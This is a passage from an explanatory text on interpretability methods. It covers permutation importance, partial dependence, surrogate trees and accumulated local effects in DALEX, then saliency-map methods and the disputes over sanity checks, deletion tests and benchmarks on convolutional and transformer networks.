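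Suppose the mixed model, 4A + 8 × |B − C|, predicts every answer exactly, so that its mean squared error starts at zero. Each feature is yes half the time, so shuffling a feature gives about half the rows the wrong value. A wrong value of A changes the output by 4, so the mean squared error rises by 16 / 2 = 8. A wrong value of B or C reverses whether B and C differ, which changes the output by 8, so the error rises by 64 / 2 = 32. By this measure B and C are each four times as important as A, although their SHAP bars were the same length as A's. With the root mean square error they would be only twice as important, because the error would rise by 2.8 for A and 5.7 for B or C.

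The true answers affect the result too. Suppose they were 8 × |B − C|. The model would then be too high by 4 whenever A is yes, for a mean squared error of 8. Shuffling A would move those errors to other rows without changing how many there are, so A's importance would be zero, even though switching A would change every prediction by 4. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, which can differ from how much its predictions depend on it.

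For the same reason, importance can differ between the training data and new data. A model may have learned an accidental pattern that helps only on the rows it trained on. Dandl and colleagues recommend computing the measure on separate test data. Importance can also be negative. In one comparison in *Variable's Importance*, shuffling the district column lowered the loss of a support vector machine model from 985 to 950. A feature with negative importance still affects the model's predictions, because shuffling a feature the model ignores would not change the loss.

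In Biecek's apartment comparison, district and floor area are the most important features for both models, but the importance of construction year is almost zero for the linear model and well above zero for the forest. DALEX starts each bar at the model's original loss, so the plot shows both how accurate the model was and how much accuracy it lost when a feature was shuffled. *Variable's Importance* reports the same contrast for a forest that is much less accurate than the linear model. Shuffling construction year leaves the linear model's loss at 282 but raises the forest's from 803 to 852.

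### Partial dependence

Importance carries no information about direction. For that, DALEX plots partial dependence, the model's average output when one feature is set to a chosen value for every data point. It starts from ceteris-paribus curves. Each curve takes one row, varies one feature, holds the others fixed and plots the model's output. Averaging the curves for all the rows gives the partial dependence of feature j at the value z:

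PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to z)

The formula does not use the true answers, so the curve describes the model's output, not its accuracy. DALEX usually averages over a random sample of rows. The default sample is 100 rows in R, according to *Partial-dependence Profiles*, another handbook chapter, and 300 in Python, according to PyPI. A small group of cases with an unusual response may therefore have little or no influence on the curve.

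Setting A to no in every row of the mixed model gives outputs of 0 and 8 in equal numbers, for an average of 4. Setting it to yes gives 4 and 12, for an average of 8. A's curve therefore rises from 4 to 8, which matches the rule exactly. B's curve is flat, with an average of 6 at either value, because raising B adds 8 in half the rows and subtracts 8 in the other half. C's curve is also flat.

The forest's curve for construction year in the apartment data is U-shaped, with the highest predicted prices for very old and very new buildings. The data are artificial and were designed to reflect the poorer materials used in rapid building after the Second World War. The linear model can't fit a U shape with a straight line, so it gives construction year almost no weight, which explains why shuffling the year had so little effect. This may also explain the two clumps of residuals, since ignoring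 the year would make predicted prices too high for buildings from the middle period and too low for the rest.

*Partial-dependence Profiles* concludes from this comparison that the linear model could improve if the analyst gave it a suitably transformed construction year. The chapter also notes that the forest's curve for floor area is less steep than the linear model's. Forests tend to pull predictions towards the average, so the forest probably underestimates the effect of area.

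### When an important feature has a flat curve

Construction year in the linear model and B in the mixed model both have flat partial-dependence curves. The linear model hardly uses construction year, so the feature's permutation importance is close to zero. The mixed model uses B in every prediction, and B's permutation importance is 32. Squared errors count +8 and −8 equally, so opposite effects add up in permutation importance but cancel in partial dependence. A flat curve can mean that a feature has little or no effect, or that it has strong effects in opposite directions.

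The individual curves distinguish the two cases, and Dandl and colleagues recommend always plotting them together with the average. If the curves are parallel, the feature has the same effect for every row, and the average keeps their shape. If they are not, the feature interacts with another feature, as in B, where half of the curves would rise by 8 and the other half would fall by 8.

To find out what B interacts with, an analyst can group the rows by another feature. When C is no, B's average curve rises from 2 to 10, and when C is yes, it falls from 10 to 2. Grouping by A would give two flat curves, one at 4 and one at 8, so the method works only if the analyst tries the right feature. In the handbook's Titanic example, grouping by sex shows that the forest's predicted survival varies less with age for women than for men. DALEX can also cluster curves by shape, which doesn't require choosing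 a grouping feature. On the Titanic data, this separated passengers whose predicted survival fell sharply over the childhood years from others for whom it fell steadily or barely changed. The analyst still has to find out which features are responsible for the clusters.

Partial dependence also works for two features at once. For B and C together, the average output is 2 when they are the same and 10 when they differ. This joint plot and A's curve together recover the whole mixed model. For example, when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, A's curve gives 8 and the joint plot gives 10. Adding these and subtracting the overall average of 6 gives the correct output of 12. But a model with ten features has 45 pairs to check, and one with 79 has 3,081. An interaction among three features might not appear in any of the two-feature plots.

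In the apartment example, nearly all the random forest's curves for construction year have the same U shape, and the curves for different districts are roughly parallel. *Partial-dependence Profiles* finds little evidence of a strong interaction, so averaging the curves loses little information. The example is good evidence that these plots can reveal a curved relationship that a simpler model missed, but it is a weak test of whether they reveal how features combine.

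### Surrogate trees

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. The analyst fits it to the complex model's predictions instead of the real outcomes. Baniecki and colleagues use a small decision tree, and the Python package can also fit a linear model.

The surrogate tree is only as informative about the original model as its predictions are close to that model's. Dandl and colleagues check this match using iml, a package similar to DALEX. Their original model adds up many decision trees to classify loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Their surrogate is a single tree with two levels of questions, the first about the applicant's checking account. It agrees with the original model on 82 per cent of 330 applicants, which they consider good enough to interpret the tree.

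That figure is less impressive given that the complex model classified 284 of the 330 applicants as good risks. A surrogate that always answered "good" would have agreed with it 86 per cent of the time. The tree did find 26 of the 46 applicants whom the complex model classified as bad risks, whereas always answering "good" would have found none. But it also labelled as bad 39 applicants whom the complex model considered good, so anyone who used the tree to understand the model's rejections would often be explaining rejections that the model never made.

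A surrogate can also miss an interaction entirely. Common tree-building algorithms choose each split for its immediate benefit. In the mixed model, splitting on B or C alone brings no benefit, because the average output is 6 on both sides. Such an algorithm would split on A first, and the next split would bring no improvement. If the analyst allowed only two levels, the tree would predict 4 when A is no and 8 when A is yes, which accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the model's output. A two-level tree that split on B and then on C would account for four-fifths, and a three-level tree could reproduce the model exactly. The surrogate thus depends on the algorithm and the size limit as well as on the model.

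### Impossible inputs

Shuffling a column is meant to break its link with the true answers, but it also breaks its link with every other feature. The handbook chapter *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives the example of an implausible apartment with five rooms and 20 square metres. Partial dependence also creates such apartments, because it gives every row the same floor area regardless of the number of rooms. SHAP has the same problem when it replaces feature values.

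The effect can be large. Take again a dataset in which B equals A in every row and each is yes half the time. Three models could then give identical predictions on all the real rows: 4A, 2A + 2B, and 4A plus 8 if A and B differ. If all three match the true answers, their mean squared error rises as follows:

| Values shuffled | 4A | 2A + 2B | 4A, plus 8 if A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8 | 2 | 40 |
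| B alone | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| A and B together, as pairs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A, only among rows with the same B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B has an importance of 32 in the model with the extra term, although that term never affects the model's predictions on real data. The model's partial dependence curve for A rises from 4 to 8, although its predictions on real data are always 0 or 4. This behaviour is part of the model and could matter if it received unusual inputs after deployment.

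Correlation can raise or lower a feature's importance. *Feature Importance*, an online course chapter, warns that permutation importance tends to rate correlated features higher. *Variable's Importance* describes how random forests spread importance across correlated features, as 2A + 2B does in the table. In the Titanic data, for example, ticket price is closely correlated with travel class. Price is important in the forest but not in the other two models the chapter compares.

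One remedy is to shuffle correlated features together, so that each row receives a pair of values that occurred together in the data. *Variable's Importance* suggests this for ticket price and class, which both reflect a passenger's wealth. In the table, joint shuffling gives 8 for all three models and creates no impossible rows. It doesn't show which of the two features a model uses, and it still breaks the pair's links with other features.

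Conditional shuffling swaps a feature's values only among rows that are similar in their other features, so a five-room apartment would get the floor area of another large apartment. This avoids most impossible inputs, but the importance then measures what a feature adds to the information in the other features. In the table, A gets zero even for the model 4A, which uses only A, because A takes only one value among rows with the same B. Conditional importance is useful for deciding which data to collect, but it can hide a feature on which the model depends completely.

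### Accumulated local effects

For curves, Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects, which change each row only slightly. The method divides a feature's range into intervals. For every row in an interval, it sets the feature first to the top and then to the bottom of the interval and takes the difference between the two outputs. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

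ALEⱼ(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ with feature j at the top of interval k) − f(xᵢ with feature j at the bottom of interval k) ] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to z, and the inner sum over the nₖ rows in interval k. The constant only moves the whole curve up or down. A two-room apartment of 47 square metres would contribute its predictions at, say, 40 and 50 square metres, which are both realistic sizes, but never at 200.

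*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* shows the difference with the model (x₁ + 1) × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Because x₂ averages zero, the partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere. But a small increase in x₁ alone lowers the output when x₂ is negative and raises it when x₂ is positive. The accumulated curve is therefore x₁² / 2 plus a constant, which falls until x₁ reaches zero and then rises.

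DALEX's conditional profile also avoids unrealistic inputs. It averages the model's output over rows with similar values of x₁, without taking differences. However, like conditioning in SHAP, it attributes to a feature the effects of other features correlated with it. For the model 4A, with B always equal to A, the conditional profile of B rises from 0 to 4. The accumulated curve for B is correctly flat, because changing B alone never changes the output.

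Taking small steps leaves other problems unsolved. B's accumulated curve in the mixed model is still flat because the increases and decreases of 8 cancel within the interval. The curve also doesn't show what a large change to one case would do. In the handbook's example, the accumulated curve for x₁ has the same height at −1 and 1, but moving x₁ from −1 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1 would raise the output from 0 to 2. A yes/no feature can't change by a small step, so if B always equals A, changing B in any row produces an impossible input.

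In the apartment data, the forest's partial dependence and accumulated curves for floor area are parallel. The handbook chapter takes this as a sign that the effect of area does not depend on the other features. The inference has some support there because area and number of rooms are correlated. It would fail for the mixed model, because when features are independent, the two methods give curves of the same shape whether or not the features interact.

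### Break-down plots

For a single prediction, DALEX offers the break-down plot. It fixes one feature after another, as SHAP does under replacement, but uses one order instead of averaging over all orders. This makes it much faster to compute, but the result depends on the order. For the mixed model at A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the order A, B, C attributes 2 to A, 0 to B and 4 to C, while the order A, C, B attributes 4 to B and 0 to C. In a model without interactions, every order gives the same attributions. Dandl and colleagues report that break-down and SHAP usually give similar results and differ when a model has many complex interactions.

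DALEX lets the analyst set the order of the features, and otherwise sets it by a rule of thumb. Dandl and colleagues suggest setting it by hand when one feature makes sense only in light of another, as pregnancy does in light of sex. *Explaining Models and Predictions* shows how much the order can affect the explanation of a random forest's prediction for one house. The prediction is 4.969, against an average of 5.221. In the forest's default order, the construction year and the living area account for almost equal parts of the difference, −0.076 and −0.075. When the chapter applies a linear model's default order to the forest, the relative importance of the features changes, though the forest and its prediction stay the same.

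## How are saliency maps made, and do they reflect the model?

DALEX's tools and KernelSHAP work by running a model on altered inputs. This takes a lot of computation for images, since even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, far too many to reveal in every possible order. Many saliency methods avoid this problem by using a neural network's internal calculations.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, and in many networks a function called a ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. The last layer produces a score for every class, such as "dog" or "boat". Backpropagation, an algorithm that developers also use to train networks, works backwards through the layers from one class's score to the pixels. In a single pass, it finds the rate at which the score changes with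 each pixel, and these rates together form the gradient.

### Gradient maps

The simplest saliency map displays the size of the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, define the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j as

Mᵢⱼ = maxₖ | ∂S / ∂xᵢⱼₖ |

where S is the score of the chosen class and k runs over the red, green and blue channels. A bright pixel is one where a slight change would have a large effect on the score. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise the score or lower it.

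Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, in which each pixel has one fixed weight. A network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it for images very similar to a given one. The map therefore describes the effect of tiny changes to the picture, not of large ones such as removing the dog's ears. They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object and used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose system was trained to locate objects. This was a good result for a network that had learned only from image labels. It is evidence that the maps fall on objects, but it doesn't show that they reflect how the model decides.

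Gradient maps often look like noise. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∂S(x + gₙ) / ∂x

Each gₙ is a fresh sample of noise. A bright pixel is one the score is sensitive to, on average, across slightly different versions of the image. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradient instead of the mean, so a bright pixel is one whose influence varies a lot from copy to copy. In a linear model the gradient never varies, so a VarGrad map would be black everywhere.

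Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. This gives sharper pictures, but the result is no longer the model's actual gradient. A bright pixel shows how the score depends on that pixel when those negative gradients are left out.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

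f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises steadily until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function has saturated, so the gradient is 0 and the pixel would be black in a plain gradient map, although lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad helps only a little. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about 16 per cent of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.16.

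Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, for an average of ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference between f(2) and f(0). Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score. A bright pixel accounts for a large part of that difference. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

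The answer depends on the baseline. From a baseline of −1, the same input gets 3 × ⅔ = 2, and from a baseline of 1 it gets 0, because the output is already 1 there. With several features, the baseline also changes how they share the credit. Take the mixed model, 4A + 8 × |B − C|, and suppose that its features can take values between 0 and 1, as pixels can. For the input A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, three baselines give three different explanations:

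| Baseline (A, B, C) | Output at baseline | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In each row, the attributions and the baseline's output add up to the model's output of 12. But C gets zero with the first baseline and as much as B with the third. With the second, B and C both get zero because they become more alike along the path and then less alike, and the two effects cancel.

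Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, as C does in the first row. With a black baseline, black pixels are therefore never bright in the map, even if the network recognises a penguin by its black feathers. One alternative is to average the attributions over many baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the averaged attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines, much as SHAP values do.

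The straight path used by integrated gradients is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths keep the method's main properties, including completeness, but may treat interchangeable features unequally. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients was the only path method without this defect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of conditions that do uniquely identify the method.

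Even a unique method can give different results from another reasonable method. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, when the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

### Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and other methods

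Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, looks at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM gives each activation map Aᵏ a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the Z cells of the grid, and then adds up the weighted maps:

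αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Suppose one filter responds to ears and has a weight of 2 for "dog", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −1. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the map has a value of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Bright areas are therefore where the network detects patterns that, on average, raise the class score, and the map doesn't show which areas count against the class. The map is also coarse, because in many networks the last grid has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of a standard image.

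Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Bright pixels are those that receive a large share of the score. The rules for dividing relevance differ by type of layer, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can therefore get different maps. This is a serious defect if the map is meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but it matters less to someone tracing the calculation inside one network.

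Other methods treat the network as a black box, or use parts that only some networks have. Vision transformers, for example, cut an image into patches. In each layer, numbers called attention weights set how much information each patch takes from the others.

| Method | How it makes a map | What a bright area means |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Slides a grey or black patch across the image and records the fall in the class score | Covering the area lowers the score |
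| RISE | Hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the score | The score tends to be high when the area is visible |
| LIME | Hides groups of neighbouring pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting scores | The group has a large coefficient in that linear model |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map | Both maps are bright there |
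| Attention rollout | Combines the attention weights of all layers in a vision transformer | The final layer takes much of its information from there |

Attention rollout doesn't use the class score, so it produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

### What happens when the weights are scrambled?

A picture can be convincing without depending on the model. An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions, can outline a bird without any knowledge of birds. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look much like an edge detector's output, and they devised two tests of whether the maps depend on what a network has learned.

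In its first test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the input. For Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, removing everything it had learned took 17 stages. A variant of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. The second test shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, either change should alter the map substantially.

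Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of how much the maps changed. One was rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order in both maps and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with both signed and absolute attribution values. For photographs, they also used two measures of visual structure, including the structural similarity index (SSIM). As a check, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

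Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues also used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its guided-backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input both gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of scrambling, and the maps' absolute values stayed highly correlated with those of the original maps. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the shape of the bird remains visible regardless of the gradient. An analyst who looked only at the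 picture could mistake a map from an untrained network for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also show why untrained networks produce outlines. In a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, such as clear sky, and changes at an edge. The network's architecture therefore produces outlines without any training.

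### Disputes over the scrambling tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the result. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, as a trained one should. Similar maps from the two networks would then be due to the images rather than the saliency method. ImageNet photographs, which usually have a single object near the centre, could cause the same problem.

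They therefore designed tasks on which trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a certain group of classes. It reached about 77 per cent accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation maps for the trained network highlighted the object that determined the label, while maps for untrained networks highlighted both objects.

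This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can be sensitive to the model, although Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps and not on similarity scores. But with an ordinary photograph, such as one of a single bird in the middle of the picture, someone looking at the guided-backpropagation map still can't tell whether the network has learned anything about birds. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the scrambling test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

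The similarity measures have problems too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that when two maps are not negatively correlated, SSIM is lowest if they are statistically unrelated. A method that drew fresh random noise for every image would therefore score very well on the randomization test. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why those maps did so well. The choice of measure also affects the results for other methods. In Adebayo and colleagues' results for Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores are close to those of the two methods that failed, although they counted Grad-CAM as passing overall. Binder and colleagues also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the map values.

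Binder and colleagues also object to the order of scrambling. Starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and those layers already determine much of what the network can respond to. If they don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, another image classifier, by scrambling everything above the twelfth layer. The LRP maps still marked the golf ball and the flagstick and left the grass dark. A faithful map should do this, but under this test it counts against the method.

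They also calculated how often random weights would overturn the lower layers' pattern. In one case, a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, with every strong signal ten times as large as every weak one. When the strong signals' total contribution is positive, the weak signals' total exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. In ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that carry signals around layers, scrambling a single layer left the class scores closely correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

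These arguments led Binder and colleagues to treat the test as pass or fail, not as a way to rank methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) similarly describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The criticism also led to several revisions of the test. Yona and Greenfeld include the task in the test and compare maps on tasks where the right answer is known. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the parts of the image to which the lower layers respond, leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, or possibly scrambling from the input upwards. They acknowledge that the first two options are hard to define for every type of network.

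Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable, and found that the rank correlations between maps made before and after scrambling the weights were low. The paper takes this as a sign that the bright regions are the regions the model uses. Low correlations rule out a map that ignores the weights, but by Binder and colleagues' argument, a noisy map could produce them too.

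### Deleting pixels

Deletion tests change the image while keeping the model fixed. The tester removes the pixels from the image that are brightest in the map, then the next brightest, and records how the class score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the brightest pixels first. The area under the resulting curve gives a single number for each method.

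These tests can contradict the scrambling tests. Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, and replaced the 30 highest-rated regions of each photograph with blurred copies. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the score much faster than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had failed the scrambling tests, yet it did better here than methods that had passed them. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, but that interest less easily explains the advantage of guided backpropagation.

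The main weakness of deletion is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers a dog's face in a photograph, the network may respond to the square as an object, or its score may fall because the whole picture is strange rather than because the face is hidden. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and said they could find no empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or in the explanation. The same problem arises when SHAP or permutation importance creates an impossible apartment. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results also depend on the size of the deleted regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one.

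Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this by deleting the highest-rated pixels from the images and training a new network on the altered set. The new network adapts to the gaps, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels carried information. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several saliency methods did little better in this test than a random ranking of the pixels.

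But the retrained network is a different model. Suppose the original outputs 4A and ignores B, while B always equals A in the data. A correct map would highlight A. After the tester deletes A and retrains, the new network can use B without losing accuracy, so the correct map would look worthless. Retraining is useful for measuring whether the deleted pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks, but it doesn't show whether the original model used them.

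The fill can also distort the result. If the deleted pixels form a bird-shaped patch of grey, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that later work found such confounding with fixed replacement values, which led to methods such as ROAD that aim to keep the altered images close to real ones. A more realistic fill reduces both problems, but someone still has to choose it, and that choice defines what counts as a missing pixel.

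### Evidence from current networks

Much of the evidence above comes from convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven vision transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs. Its most informative measure is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18.

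| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (attention across the whole image) | Swin-B (attention within local windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (simplified "linear" attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

A method that works on one type of network may fail on another. Grad-CAM does well on the first three networks and badly on the fourth. A cruder measure is based only on whether the brightest pixel falls in a box around the object, and a random point would score about 0.61. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on Swin-B but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, and integrated gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50 but 0.64 on ViT-B/16. Across all eight networks, the average correlation between the rankings of the methods was 0.35.

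Stability varied as much. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much each map changed when the image changed very slightly, with lower scores meaning greater stability. SmoothGrad was fairly stable on every network, scoring between 0.24 and 0.70. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives, scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 but 17.18 on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other, so a few images produced enormous values. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but mainly because its maps were nearly flat.

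This benchmark suggests using Grad-CAM as the default because it takes little compute, except on networks with linear attention. SmoothGrad is a reasonable choice where stability matters. But a map that falls on the object is not necessarily faithful. For the classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow, a faithful map would highlight the snow and score badly for locating the animal. Nishankar and colleagues did include two measures of faithfulness, but neither separated the methods reliably. On one measure, all the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). They used default settings that altered only 224 features at a time in images of 50,176 pixels, so larger alterations might have given a clearer answer.

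Larger deletions do separate some methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches of an image one by one from a vision transformer's input, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and took the difference between the two areas under the curve. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, AGCAM (another method for transformers) 0.37, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On the most-important-first test alone, AGCAM did slightly better than BiCAM. Attention rollout's low score is the firmest result because it trailed by a wide margin. However, the test replaced patches with zeros, so it has the usual weakness of deletion tests.

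A method can also fail on newer networks without any visible sign. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied existing LRP rules to five recent transformers and found that the total relevance either fell to zero or grew several times too large by the time it reached the pixels. The maps still highlighted the objects, so tests of location did not detect the error. Even a fixed blob, placed in the centre of every image, passed those tests. The paper's own version of LRP preserved the total on four families of transformer, but its rules do not yet cover some hybrids of convolution and attention, such as MobileViT. A correct total is weak evidence that a map is right, since a map that assigned the entire score to one arbitrary pixel would also have it. The paper therefore also compared its maps with estimated Shapley values for segments of the image. This check is more demanding,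 but it again depends on how the tester fills in the missing segments.

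## Can saliency maps explain more than one image?

A saliency map covers one prediction, and many maps are harder to combine than many SHAP values. An analyst can average the SHAP values for age over thousands of people because the age column means the same thing in every row. A pixel position has no fixed meaning, since the pixel in row 50 and column 80 may show a horse's ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

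*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using photographs of ships. Depending on the photograph, the map marks a wheelhouse, the sails or the bow. The average of the maps is a bright area in the centre of the picture, which shows almost nothing about how the model recognises a ship.

One way round this is to measure relevance on labelled objects instead of pixel positions. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For each object in a frame, they calculated

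r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

A value of 1 means that the object receives no more relevance than its size would give it. During training, the ball's value across hundreds of frames rose first, then the paddle's. After 40 to 50 of the 200 training rounds, relevance also grew at the sides of the wall, where the network was learning to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks. These values summarize many maps, but only for the objects that the researchers chose to track.

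Saliency maps also show only which parts of an image the network used, not which features of those parts. A bright patch on a bird's head could be due to the colour of the feathers, the shape of the eye or both. Averaging maps could not resolve this ambiguity, even if every photograph lined up perfectly.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, looks for groups of similar maps instead of one average. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the following steps:

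1. Compute a map for every image in a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink all the maps to the same coarse grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. The main experiments used 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and divide the maps into clusters that have many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate how many clusters there are, and pick out classes with unusually distinct ones.
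5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

The third and fourth steps use a matrix L = D − W. Each entry of W is the strength of the link between two maps, and the diagonal of D lists each map's total link strength. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of maps. For example, if four maps form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a link of strength 0.1 joined a map in one pair to a map in the other, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for such jumps, using a normalised version of L that allows comparison between classes of different sizes.

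### The horse classifier

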